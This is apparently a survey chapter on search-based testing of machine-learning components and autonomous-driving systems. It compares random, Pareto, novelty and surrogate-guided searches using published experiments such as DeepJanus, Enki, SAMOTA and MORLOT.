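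The usual score for this branch measures how far apart the three numbers are, so it slopes towards the target. Arcuri proved that with this score:

- Hill climbing, which changes one number by 1 at a time, needs a number of tests proportional to n.
- A simple evolutionary algorithm, with one parent and one mutated child per generation, needs on the order of (log n)⁵.
- The alternating variable method, which doubles its step for as long as the score improves, needs at most on the order of (log n)².

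Without the sloping part of the score, hill climbing and the alternating variable method both need on the order of n² tests, like random search. Random search needs fewer tests than hill climbing on an easy branch, such as one that requires the first number to be larger than the second. It needs about two tests whatever the value of n, while hill climbing may have to move one unit at a time and needs a number of tests proportional to n.

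Experiments alone would have given a wrong impression of the evolutionary algorithm. In runs up to n = 8,192, the formula that best fitted its results was 6,279n, compared with 1.7n for hill climbing. The proof shows that the evolutionary algorithm outperforms hill climbing once n is large enough, which Arcuri roughly estimates to be above about five million.

Lehre and Yao, whose results Arcuri summarises, studied the search for an input sequence that identifies the starting state of a finite state machine, a simple model that moves from state to state as inputs arrive. On one family of machines, the simple evolutionary algorithm needs on the order of n log n tests, while random search needs exponentially many. On another family, built like a combination lock, the evolutionary algorithm also does badly because the test results don't show when a combination is nearly correct.

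None of these problems contains a learned component or a simulator. The proofs also require all the solutions to be known in advance, and Arcuri has no theorem for genetic algorithms with a population and crossover, such as NSGA-II. The theorems support the general rule about rare failures and sloping scores, but they give no estimate of how many simulations a search of a real car will take.

### When a search finds nothing

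*Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on generating unit tests, cites Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. A guided search that finds no bugs can be especially misleading, because it may have ignored large parts of the domain.

Suppose the braking car drives at only 8 to 11 m/s, slowly enough to stop in any fog, but its detector misses the pedestrian entirely at fog levels between 0.32 and 0.33. The hill climber again starts at 8 m/s in clear air. It raises the speed to 11 m/s, then steps the fog from 0.30 to 0.35, skipping the faulty band, and on to 1, where the car stops 4.4 metres short. After 27 tests it can find no lower margin and reports no failure. The faulty band covers 1% of the domain, and the scores on either side show no sign of it.

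Random tests can put a statistical bound on the failure rate. If 1% or more of the domain failed, 300 random tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. 300 passes therefore give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, for tests drawn in that way and judged by that oracle. The climber's 27 passes support no such bound, because each test depended on the one before. A longer search does not settle the matter either, because although many search algorithms provably find a solution eventually, Arcuri points out that the proofs set no limit on how long it takes.

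### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

A search that finds failures does not show how common they are. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, tested an automated valet parking system in a simulator while a pedestrian crossed the car's path. They varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian set off. On an even grid of 15,625 tests, 558 failed, or 3.6%. One run of NSGA-II found 429 failures in 2,000 tests, or 21%, which is six times the failure rate on the grid.

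A search can also underestimate the failure rate. In the same experiment OMOPSO, a Pareto-based algorithm that moves a swarm of candidates through the domain, found only 57 failures in a run, or 2.9%, compared with 3.6% on the grid. Random search found 89, or 4.5%, and chance can explain its difference from the grid. Even the grid's figure is not a failure rate for real car parks, because the speeds of real pedestrians are not spread evenly over a range.

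Importance sampling also concentrates its tests where failures are likely, but it corrects for doing so. Let π(x) be the probability of scene x in actual use and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. Each failure counts with the weight π(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate over N tests is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the tests that failed.

This example uses the braking domain with speeds from 8 to 13 m/s and assumes that all its scenes are equally likely in use. A tester draws 500 scenes from the whole domain and 500 from a small box in the dangerous corner, where the speed is above 12.5 m/s and the fog level is above 0.95. The box covers 0.5% of the domain, so this scheme draws each scene inside it 100.5 times as often as uniform sampling would. About 43 of the 1,000 tests end in a collision. Dividing this raw share of 4.3% by 100.5 gives the true rate, 0.043%.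 Uniform sampling would need about 100,000 tests to produce as many collisions.

The correction works only if the tester knows q(x) and never sets it to zero where failures can occur. An evolutionary search usually meets neither condition. The chance that it generates a given scene depends on the population's entire history, and it may have no chance of reaching some regions within the budget. The tester can still use its results to decide where to put the box, as long as the estimate then comes from fresh draws.

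### Does a Pareto search cover the failures?

A developer who wants to find the causes of failures needs examples from the whole failing region. Sorokin and colleagues argue that Pareto optimisation is unsuited to this, whatever algorithm is used. They assume that the search optimises several numerical scores by dominance, and that the failing region has as many dimensions as there are scores. The second assumption usually holds when the oracle sets a threshold for each score. With two scores, the failures then fill an area on a plot of one score against the other, while the Pareto front is at most a curve. If no variable is redundant, the inputs that produce the front are also too thin a set to fill the failing region of the input domain.

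The earlier braking search for a low margin in light fog, now with speeds from 8 to 18 m/s, shows the effect. At any fog level the fastest car has the lowest margin, so every scene on the front has a speed of 18 m/s. A search that converged perfectly would report collisions only at 18 m/s, although they begin at 12.8 m/s in the densest fog.

The geometry describes where a search ends up, however, and a search also runs many tests on the way there. A finite set of random tests has no dimensions at all, so counting dimensions cannot show that random search covers more. Sorokin and colleagues measured that separately. They took the failing grid tests as a reference set Z and compared it with the set A of all failures that a method found during its run:

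CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) Σ (distance from z to the nearest test in A), summed over all z in Z.

A low value means every known failure has a discovered one close by. In the paper's illustration with two failing regions, a few tests in each region give 0.163, while many tests in one region and none in the other give 0.237. Finding more failures of the same kind therefore does little to lower the value.

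They ran each method ten times on the parking system, with 2,000 tests per run and three definitions of failure. They also tried a diversified NSGA-II, which rewards distance from earlier tests and replaces some of its weakest candidates with random ones. The average values were:

| Definition of failure | Share of grid that fails | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
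| Lenient | 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 | 0.171 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 | 0.272 |

Random search has the best average in every row, though its lead over NSGA-II under the strict definition is not statistically significant. It also did best under all three definitions on a handwritten-digit classifier. Averaged over both systems, diversification closed about half the gap between NSGA-II and random search, but it never put NSGA-II ahead.

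This is good evidence against relying on a plain Pareto search for coverage when failures are fairly common. On the digits, between 18% and 27% of the grid failed, which suits random search well. On the parking system, NSGA-II's value was about three times that of random search under the lenient definition but only 1.6 times under the strict one. Random search must lose its advantage once failures are rare enough. In the slower braking domain, where the failure rate is 0.04%, 2,000 random tests would find no failures, and so cover none, in more than 40% of runs.

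Sorokin and colleagues also report that, under the lenient definition, NSGA-II found its first failure after 1.5 iterations on average and random search after 5. The figure for random search looks too high. If an iteration means 40 tests, the size of NSGA-II's population, then at a failure rate of 3.6% random search should usually find a failure in the first or second iteration.

How well random search compares also depends on how one counts distinct failures. In Sorokin's experiment, also on valet parking, the search guided by support vector machines found 93 distinct failures on average, a search guided by decision trees 69, and random search 28. But two failures counted as distinct only if their scores differed enough. Two near-collisions with the same distance and speed counted as one, even if one involved a slow pedestrian and the other a fast one. They would count as different under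 a measure of input-domain coverage.

Several papers from 2026 test claims related to the argument, but not the argument itself. In *Zoom, Don't Wander* (2026), which covers more than 100 optimisation tasks in software engineering, random sampling beat Pareto methods on 68–71% of the datasets. Good solutions lay close together, so keeping the population diverse wasted effort. In *TESTNAV* (2026), where the Pareto front is broad and the goal is to find the front itself, Pareto search did better than random search. It recovered the best trade-offs between damaging a model's performance and keeping its inputs realistic, and scored 0.704 against 0.510 for random search on a measure that rewards finding those trade-offs early.

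Searches that don't use Pareto methods can also cluster. In *DreamTest* (2026), a genetic search used a surrogate model to test an agent driving a simulated DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car. The search found more kinds of failure when the surrogate was less accurate. The paper's tentative explanation is that the accurate surrogate kept the search in one dense region, where small mutations repeated the same crash. Diversification worked better in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) than it did for Sorokin and colleagues. The paper reports that, on five language-model applications, a diversified search matched random sampling's average coverage of 78% and found substantially more failures.

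## Experiments on learned components tested alone

A neural network can classify an image in milliseconds, while a driving simulation takes a minute or more. Researchers can therefore run many thousands of tests on a single network and see whether a score leads a search to the network's failures, which they cannot determine from theory. In most of these experiments, the searches easily found inputs that the network got wrong. It is harder to establish how many of those inputs a person would have got right, and whether random search would have found as many with the same budget.

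### Enki on rain, darkness and low contrast

Langford tried Enki, his novelty-search tool, on two networks. One sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as deer and truck, with 91% accuracy on the unaltered test images. The other detects 88% of the cars, cyclists, pedestrians and other objects in the KITTI street scenes.

Enki searches for contexts, which are particular settings of a condition, such as a raindrop with a given position, radius and blur. It applies each context to a sample of training images and records how the network responds. Langford also varied brightness and contrast, each with a single number from 0 to 1, and then combined all three conditions. Each search ran for 50 generations with a population of 10 and kept an archive of the 50 contexts whose effects differed most. He then applied the archived contexts to test images the search had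 not used.

His baselines were randomly drawn contexts and DeepTest, an earlier tool that selects tests by how many of the network's neurons they activate. The table shows how many percentage points lower the networks scored on Enki's tests than on the baselines' tests. The score is accuracy for CIFAR-10 and the share of objects found for KITTI.

| Condition | CIFAR-10, below random | CIFAR-10, below DeepTest | KITTI, below random | KITTI, below DeepTest |
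|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| All combined | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

These are averages over at least ten trials, and all the differences are statistically significant. The advantage is much smaller on KITTI, and against DeepTest it almost disappears when the three conditions are combined.

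Each context applies to many images, so the archive can also show a general pattern. After 30 generations, Enki had found that large drops near the centre of the image produced the widest range of effects. Langford suggests that developers could then photograph real drops of that size and position. The experiment did not compare Enki with human testers, and an engineer might have guessed that large central drops matter.

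### Black images and unequal budgets

Some of the failures under poor brightness and contrast may involve images that no network could classify. A brightness of 0 makes an image black, and a contrast of 0 makes it plain grey. The network can then only guess, and with ten equally common classes a guess is right 10% of the time. Settings just above zero are hardly better. For example, a brightness of 0.02 shrinks the range of pixel values from 0–255 to about 0–5.

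The largest drop Langford allowed on CIFAR-10 has a radius of 9 pixels in an image 32 pixels wide, so it covers about a quarter of the image. He recommends leaving an image out of the training data if a drop hides the object completely, but he does not mention doing the same for the test images, and he did not ask people to classify them. The results therefore do not show which of the network's errors were on images that a person could have classified.

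Langford also does not report how many contexts the random method drew. Enki evaluated about 500 contexts, 10 in each of 50 generations, to fill its archive of 50. If the random method drew only 50, Enki evaluated ten times as many.

Comparing averages would favour Enki even with equal budgets. Novelty search spreads its archive over the range of possible effects, while most random contexts in the experiment lowered accuracy only slightly. An archive spread evenly between 10% and 91% accuracy would average about 50%, roughly 40 points below the score on clean images, even if random search had also found every context in it. A fairer baseline would draw 500 random contexts and keep the 50 with the highest novelty.

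This objection matters most for brightness, where Enki had its largest advantage. Brightness has only one parameter, so an engineer could cover its range with 50 evenly spaced values. Fifty random values would include at least one below 0.1 more than 99% of the time. The 53-point difference therefore shows that Enki's test set was harder on average, not that the dark images were difficult to find. The raindrop has four parameters, so its differences of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on KITTI are better evidence that the search helped.

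### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. Its inventors hoped it would do for networks what branch coverage does for ordinary code. Suppose a network has ten neurons, one image activates the first six and another activates the third to the eighth. Together they reach 80% coverage, and a tool guided by coverage would next look for an image that activates the ninth or tenth. DeepXplore, DeepTest and DLFuzz all use this measure to guide their search, and DeepXplore and DLFuzz combine it with a score for misclassification.

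Langford found that this guidance can mislead a search. He plotted coverage against accuracy for every context and found a clear positive correlation (above 0.5) for brightness and contrast. The harder contexts activated fewer neurons, probably because dark or grey images send weaker signals through the network, so a search that maximises coverage would move towards the easy images. Raindrops barely changed the coverage because a drop affects only a small part of the image, so coverage could not guide a search for difficult raindrop images.

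The results for DeepTest agree with this. Subtracting the columns of the table above shows that, on CIFAR-10, DeepTest's tests were only 0.3 to 3.8 points harder than tests with random contexts. On KITTI, they were 3.9 points harder for the combined conditions and about equal for raindrops, but 3.4 points easier for brightness and 5 points easier for contrast.

Langford also cites studies in which sets of inputs with very different error rates reached similar coverage, even with finer versions of the measure. His own evidence comes from two networks and three simple image changes, so coverage may still help elsewhere. Enki records coverage as part of a network's behaviour, but it looks for contexts with different coverage rather than high coverage. Work on coverage continues in papers such as *FuzzInsight* (2026), which deals with the trade-off between efficiency and effectiveness in coverage-guided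 fuzzing, a method that repeatedly mutates inputs and saves those that reach new coverage.

### Pairs on either side of a failure

A search that only lowers the network's score can end at an image so distorted that nobody would expect the network to read it. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, which instead looks for the point at which the network's behaviour becomes wrong. Each candidate is a pair of nearly identical inputs, and the search looks for pairs in which the network handles one input correctly and the other incorrectly. Riccio and Tonella call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours.

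DeepJanus extends NSGA-II and gives every pair two scores. For digits, it computes the first score by multiplying the two images' confidence margins. The margin is the same one DeepHyperion uses, and it is negative when the network misclassifies an image. If two versions of a 5 have margins of 0.4 and 0.2, the pair scores 0.08, and if a mutation lowers the second margin to 0.05, the score falls to 0.02. If the network misclassifies one of the two images, the product turns negative and the tool sets the score to −1, the best possible value. Lowering the misclassified image's margin further therefore does not improve the score.

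The other score keeps the pairs tight and varied. For a pair x with members m₁ and m₂ and an archive A of earlier frontier pairs, the search maximises

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest pair in A) − k · (distance between m₁ and m₂)

with k = 0.1 for digits. A new frontier pair enters the archive if it is far enough from all the others. If it is too close to one of them, the tool keeps whichever pair has the more similar members. Each run on digits used a population of 100 and 4,000 generations, or about 400,000 new pairs. At 1.2 minutes per test, a driving simulator would need about eleven months for that many.

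Riccio and Tonella trained the same digit classifier twice, once well (99.1% accuracy on test images) and once badly (84.3%). They took 90 misread images from the frontier of each and asked 20 online workers which digits they saw. The workers recognised the original digit in 69 of the good classifier's images and in 82 of the bad one's. Their average confidence in the digits they recognised, on a scale from −2 to 2, was also lower for the good classifier's images (0.46) than for the bad one's (1.52).

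DeepJanus is based on the idea that a good system should fail only on inputs outside its intended use. Even the good classifier did not meet this standard, because people could read 77% of the digits it got wrong. However, only one person judged each image, and the low confidence suggests that many were borderline.

The frontier's examples are more useful to a developer than its size, because test accuracy already shows that the 99% classifier is better than the 84% one. DeepJanus's misread images were an average distance of 10.60 from a plain printed digit for the good classifier and 10.33 for the bad one, a significant but small difference. For DLFuzz, which changes individual pixels, the distances were 9.89 and 9.98, so its results did not distinguish the two classifiers. Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz but not with random search.

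Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, work with data made up of separate features, such as a loan applicant's age and income. They look for pairs of inputs that lie within a distance δ of each other but that the classifier puts in different classes. A search can find such pairs without knowing the right answers. For example, it might find that a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and accepts an otherwise identical one who earns £30,010. Someone at the bank still has to decide whether that is a sensible place for the border between the classes. Zhu and Bayley tried their strategies on 10 hand-written classifiers and 48 trained models and report that finding borders took little computation for both kinds.

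### Failures on a feature map

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a digit classifier with DeepHyperion, their map-filling tool. Each map combined two of three features: stroke boldness, stroke discontinuity and the slant of the digit. They ran DeepHyperion, DeepJanus and DLFuzz for an hour each and repeated the runs 30 times, always starting from images of a 5.

DeepHyperion found between about 1,160 and 7,290 misread images per run, depending on the features, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. Comparing totals is unfair to DeepJanus, which discards most pairs that resemble one it already has. The number of map cells that contain a failure is more informative, because similar images in one cell count only once. DeepHyperion reached more than 100 such cells with every pair of features, and for slant and boldness it reached over 250 more than the next best tool. It had an advantage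 here too, because it is designed to fill cells and the other tools do not use the map. As with DeepJanus, the baselines did not include random search.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also use the map to look for combinations of features that cause failures. For each cell, they divide the number of failing images by the number of images the search generated there. They call a combination risky only if this share is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65, which guards against chance results in cells with few images. With a 95% interval, five failures out of five are not enough because the lower end is only 0.57, but eight out of eight are enough because it rises to 0.68. As with other searches, the share is not a failure rate for real handwriting.

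DeepHyperion's scoring also creates a risk of counting correct classifications as failures. In each cell it keeps the image with the lowest margin, so it keeps a 5 that the network classifies as a 6 with high confidence over one that is barely misclassified. One way to produce such an image is to bend the strokes of the 5 until they form a 6. The network's answer is then correct, but the tool counts a failure because the image started as a 5. DeepJanus reduces this risk because it rewards pairs whose members stay close together, and further changes don't improve the score once the network's answer has changed.

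### How many of the failures are real

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) showed the output of five generators to 220 people to find out how often it was invalid. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image may still have changed its label, for example from a 5 to a 6. A reported failure is real only if the image is valid and has kept its label.

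The test generators change images in different ways. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, and DeepJanus alters the curves of a digit. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image like those in its training data. Sinvad changes one of these numbers at a time, guided by how likely the classifier is to get the resulting image wrong. Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generative model's early layers. Both methods keep the search close to realistic images, which helps because most random arrangements of pixels don't show anything recognizable.

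The tests covered handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each tool produced 100 failing images for each of the first two tasks, starting from a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, starting from a pizza. Two people classified each image, and Riccio and Tonella excluded those on which the two disagreed about validity. Each table cell gives the percentage of images judged valid, then the percentage of those valid images that kept their label.

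| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad (generative) | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations (generative) | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus (curves) | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tried |

The share of valid inputs overstates how well a tool finds real failures. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Of the 100 house numbers Sinvad reported as failures, people confirmed about 6 as real mistakes by the classifier, compared with about 35 for DLFuzz and 41 for DeepXplore. Counts of reported failures are therefore a misleading way to compare these tools, since Sinvad would have to report about six times as many as DLFuzz to match its number of real ones.

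Sinvad's result shows a limit of constraining a search with a generative model. The constraint keeps the pictures looking like house numbers, but it does not fix which digit they show. The search looks for pictures that the classifier does not classify as a 5, and the easiest way to produce one is to generate a different digit.

A generative model also has to suit the task. On ImageNet, some of Sinvad's pictures were incoherent patchworks, and the two judges agreed on only half of them. DeepJanus had a similar problem with house numbers. It traced them with the curves Riccio and Tonella had designed for handwritten digits, which turned colour photographs into black-and-white outlines. People confirmed only about 4 of its 100 failures on house numbers, compared with about 89 on handwritten digits.

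DeepRoad uses a generative model that, according to Langford, learns from real examples to turn images of clear roads into snowy ones. The tester does not have to write a formula for snow, but needs plenty of snowy photographs and has less control over what the model changes.

DLFuzz scores high because it adds faint noise to an existing image, and a person usually sees no difference. The resulting images can be valid without being realistic, since Riccio and Tonella point out that such noise rarely occurs in practice unless the camera is faulty. They consider the pixel-changing tools more useful for testing security, where an attacker may add the noise on purpose. These tools also stay close to their starting images, so a developer learns little about how the network handles, for example, a 5 in unfamiliar handwriting.

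Riccio and Tonella also tested whether software could replace the human judges. Both programs they tried use a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds images poorly when they differ from its training data, so a large error suggests an invalid image. The programs accepted 84% of all the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, although people could read most of the digits. This was mainly because the training images had perfectly black backgrounds. The programs accepted all of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, including the patchworks, because the details resembled the training images even when the whole picture made no sense.

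The figures from human judges also have weaknesses. The judges disagreed on about a quarter of the house numbers, and leaving these out probably raised the scores by removing the most ambiguous images. For ImageNet, the judges chose from four answers, including the original class and the classifier's answer, which may have helped them recognise a distorted image of a pizza. With only 20 images per tool, even a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 86%.

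The classifiers in the study, such as LeNet and VGG16, are far weaker than current vision models, so the percentages may not carry over. In the earlier DeepJanus results, people failed to recognise 9% of the digits misclassified by the badly trained classifier, but 23% of those misclassified by the good one. This suggests that as a network improves, its remaining failures lie further from ordinary images, so testers may need to check more of them by hand.

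### Changes that keep the meaning of code

When the input is program code, a tester can avoid much of this problem, because some edits provably leave a program's behaviour unchanged. In *Searching for Quality*, Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023) used such edits to test Code2Vec, a network that reads the body of a Java method and suggests a name for it. If an edit does not change what the method does, the right name should stay the same.

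The experiment used seven kinds of program edit, such as renaming a variable or parameter, adding an unused variable, wrapping an expression in a condition that is always true, and adding zero to a number. A genetic algorithm with a population of 10 searched for lists of up to 20 such edits. Like Enki, it tested each candidate on many examples, since a developer would learn little about how to improve the network from a single misnamed method. It looked for the edits that lowered the network's average score the most, whereas Enki looks for varied effects.

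The score was F1, which measures how well the words in the suggested name match those in the real one. If the real name is "get user name" and the network suggests "get name", all the suggested words are right but one of the three real words is missing, so F1 is 0.8. Applis and colleagues ran the genetic search and a random search ten times each on a sample of 350 methods, with a six-hour limit for both.

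The genetic search lowered the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.40, and random search lowered it to 0.47. The reported fall of "10%" is 10 percentage points, or a fifth of the original score. Extra time cannot explain the difference, because the genetic search could stop early when it no longer improved, and most runs ended after about four hours. The comparison with random search is therefore better controlled than Enki's.

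The number of edits may partly explain this result. The score fell almost in proportion to how many edits a list contained, and the genetic algorithm's mutations added edits more often than they removed them. When Applis and colleagues tried to reward large drops achieved with few edits, the search did little better than random. But the algorithm also changed which kinds of edits it used. Over the generations, it increasingly wrapped code in conditions that are always true or in functions that return their input unchanged, while renaming variables became the rarest edit.

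Code2Vec's design suggests why. It represents a method as a tree of nested parts and, by default, samples 200 paths through it. Renaming a variable adds no nodes to the tree, but a condition that is always true adds six, which create new paths that can crowd out informative ones. This gives developers a specific weakness to work on, although few programmers would write a method full of pointless conditions, even though it is valid code.

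Applis and colleagues also tried to raise the F1 score and to change the mean reciprocal rank, which depends on how high the correct name appears in the network's list of suggestions. Neither attempt did better than random search. Oddly, the search that lowered F1 also raised the mean reciprocal rank, from 0.56 to 0.68, so suitable edits existed, but the search for edits that would raise it did not find them. The researchers suspect that the cause is the genetic search, its settings, or Code2Vec being trained only on F1, and they propose repeating the experiment with models trained on each measure.

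## Experiments on whole systems in simulation

A tester can usually run only a few dozen to a few thousand tests on a whole car, because each one is a simulated drive that takes one to ten minutes. But the failures are collisions and lane departures rather than wrong labels, so they are directly relevant to the car's safety.

### How the experiments work

Researchers choose a driving system and a simulator, decide which features of the scene the search may change, and give every method the same budget. They run each method 10 to 30 times because the methods are randomized. They usually compare the runs with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the results of two methods together and gives a p-value for the difference in ranks.

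Most papers report an effect size such as Vargha and Delaney's Â alongside the p-value, because a p-value does not show how large a difference is. Â is the probability that a randomly chosen run of method A beats a randomly chosen run of method B, counting a tie as half a win. Suppose three runs of A violate 3, 2 and 2 safety requirements, and three runs of B violate 2, 1 and 1. A wins seven of the nine pairings and ties two, so Â = 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.71 large.

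Â can be large even when the difference between methods is small. If every run of A violates two requirements and every run of B violates one, Â is 1, its highest possible value. The statistics also account only for the randomness of the methods, so thirty runs on one car are good evidence about what another run on that car would find, but not about what runs on a different car would find.

Six experiments follow this design. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested an emergency braking system together with IEE, an automotive sensor maker. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* (Ul Haq, 2022) describes tests of two driving systems with two new methods, SAMOTA and MORLOT. Sharifi and colleagues applied MLCSHE, their two-population search, to the obstacle detector inside one of those systems. *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments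 for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) describes trials of the AmbieGen tool on a car and a mobile robot.

| Study | Method | System | Simulator | Budget per run | Runs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues | NSGA-II with decision trees | Emergency braking | PreScan | 24 hours | 15 | NSGA-II |
| Ul Haq | SAMOTA | Pylot | CARLA | 2 hours | 20 | MOSA, FITEST, random search |
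| Ul Haq | MORLOT | TransFuser | CARLA | 4 hours | 10 on each of three roads | MOSA, FITEST, random search |
| Sharifi and colleagues | MLCSHE | Pylot | CARLA | 1,300 simulations | 10 | Genetic algorithm, random search |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | AmbieGen | Lane-keeping car | BeamNG | 2 hours | 30 | Frenetic, random search, search on the full simulator |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | AmbieGen | Pioneer 3-AT robot | Player/Stage | 2 hours | 30 | Random search |

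In every case the baseline is another algorithm rather than human testers.

The systems also differ in how much of each was learned from data. TransFuser is an end-to-end driving model, in which one network turns a camera image and laser-scanner readings into a path for the car. When Ul Haq chose it, it was the highest-ranked public system on one track of the leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Pylot is a more traditional chain of modules, with separate networks for tasks such as detecting obstacles and traffic lights. The braking system is also modular. The lane-keeping car uses the BeamNG simulator's built-in driver, which Humeniuk and colleagues describe as a network that maps camera images to steering angles.

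The robot plans a route and steers around obstacles by fixed rules, with no learned component. The results from this experiment are therefore evidence about search, but not about learning-enabled systems. All six experiments used systems from 2022 or earlier, so their figures do not describe current driving models.

### Emergency braking

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues began this line of work in 2016 with a multi-objective search for failures of a pedestrian-detection system. The search changed only properties of moving objects, such as the pedestrian's speed and position. To reduce the number of simulations, they trained neural networks as surrogates. Humeniuk and colleagues point out that engineers have to retrain such a network whenever they change the parameters of the model it imitates.

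The 2018 study added weather and road shape to the search and used decision trees to guide it towards dangerous regions. It counted a scene as critical if it involved a fast collision with a pedestrian whom the system had recognised. Over 15 runs, the search with trees found 731 distinct critical scenes, 78% more than the 411 found by plain NSGA-II.

The search with trees found 78% more distinct critical scenes because it produced more distinct scenes altogether (1,045 against 708) and a larger share of them was critical (70% against 58%). At 1.2 minutes per simulation, a 24-hour run has time for about 1,200 scenes, but the counts average only about 49 and 27 critical scenes per run. The counts presumably include only the best scenes each run returned, not every failure it found.

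The experiment also counted two scenes as distinct if they differed in a single listed value, such as a visibility of 200 metres instead of 210, so the totals do not measure how many different causes of failure the search found. It did not include random search, which would also have found many failures if random scenes were critical nearly as often as those in the early tree described above (21%).

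Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also compared the Pareto fronts of the two methods. The front from the search with trees had the better hypervolume (Â = 0.9), a measure of how much of the space of possible scores a front dominates, and was more evenly spread. It was not significantly closer to the best front known from all the runs (p = 0.07).

The trees are useful on their own because they describe where the failures lie. Over five to seven rounds, the regions they marked as critical shrank from 17.2% of the input space to 3.5% on average. The share of critical scenes that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. However, the researchers measured this on the same scenes they had used to build the trees, and after the first round the search added scenes only from inside the marked regions. The better fit therefore does not show how many failures lie outside those regions.

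Three senior engineers at IEE, one of whom had worked on the study, then looked at the regions from the best-fitting tree. In one region, a car drives faster than about 36 km/h round a bend with a radius of 15 to 40 metres while a pedestrian crosses slowly. The engineers said this matched their intuition, because the pedestrian comes into the camera's view late on a bend.

In the first results, curved roads did not appear dangerous at all. The team traced this to an error in the system's time-to-collision output, which had caused some real collisions to count as harmless.

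Another study from 2018 introduced FITEST, a many-objective search for conflicts between the driver-assistance features of one car. Ul Haq later used FITEST as a baseline, and in his experiments it did no better than random search.

### When the budget allows only a few generations

Ul Haq tested Pylot against six requirements. The car had to follow the centre of its lane, obey traffic rules, reach its destination in time, and avoid hitting vehicles, pedestrians and static objects. A run's score is the share of these requirements that at least one test violates. Since Pylot may never violate some of them, Ul Haq uses the scores only to compare methods.

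Each simulated drive took five to ten minutes, so in two hours MOSA and FITEST completed only about five generations of six scenes each, which gave them little chance to improve on their first scenes. Neither found violations of significantly more requirements than random search did (Â = 0.56 for MOSA and 0.52 for FITEST).

SAMOTA runs most of its generations on surrogate models and simulates only the scenes that these models predict to be most dangerous or for which their predictions differ most. This let it complete more than 800 generations in the same two hours. It clearly beat random search (Â = 0.81), MOSA (0.75) and FITEST (0.74). Ul Haq expects its lead over MOSA and FITEST to shrink in much longer runs, but considers runs of that length unrealistic.

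In a separate experiment on the same car, SAMOTA's local surrogates, each trained on one cluster of promising scenes, led to more dangerous scenes than a single surrogate trained on all the promising scenes. This held for all three types of surrogate that Ul Haq tried, with Â between 0.76 and 0.90.

A second version of SAMOTA started from 587 scenes that Ul Haq had already simulated. He had chosen them by combinatorial testing rather than by searching for failures, so that every permitted combination of values for any four attributes appeared in at least one scene. This version was ahead for the first hour, but after two hours the difference was not significant (Â = 0.56).

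The 587 simulations did not count towards the two hours, although at five minutes each they would take about two days. A team with old test results can use them without spending extra simulation time, but a team without any would do better to start searching at once. The experiment does not directly compare combinatorial testing with search, because the 587 scenes served only as a starting point.

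### Changing the scene during the drive

In the SAMOTA experiment, settings such as the weather stay fixed once the car sets off. But at every time step, the reinforcement-learning method MORLOT can adjust the fog, rain and light, the speed and direction of a pedestrian, and the throttle and steering of the vehicle in front. In an example from Ul Haq, MORLOT makes the road wet, thickens the fog and lets the vehicle in front pull away, so that the tested car speeds up. It then makes the vehicle in front slow down abruptly.

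Ul Haq tested TransFuser on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, using the same kind of score as for SAMOTA. The table gives Â for the method named first in each row, so a value below 0.5 means this method did worse.

| Comparison | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT against random search | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| MORLOT against MOSA | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
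| MORLOT against FITEST | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MOSA against random search | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| FITEST against random search | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

MORLOT was significantly better than every alternative on every road, and its lead grew as the runs went on. MOSA and FITEST scored below random search on all three roads, although the difference was significant only for MOSA on the right turn.

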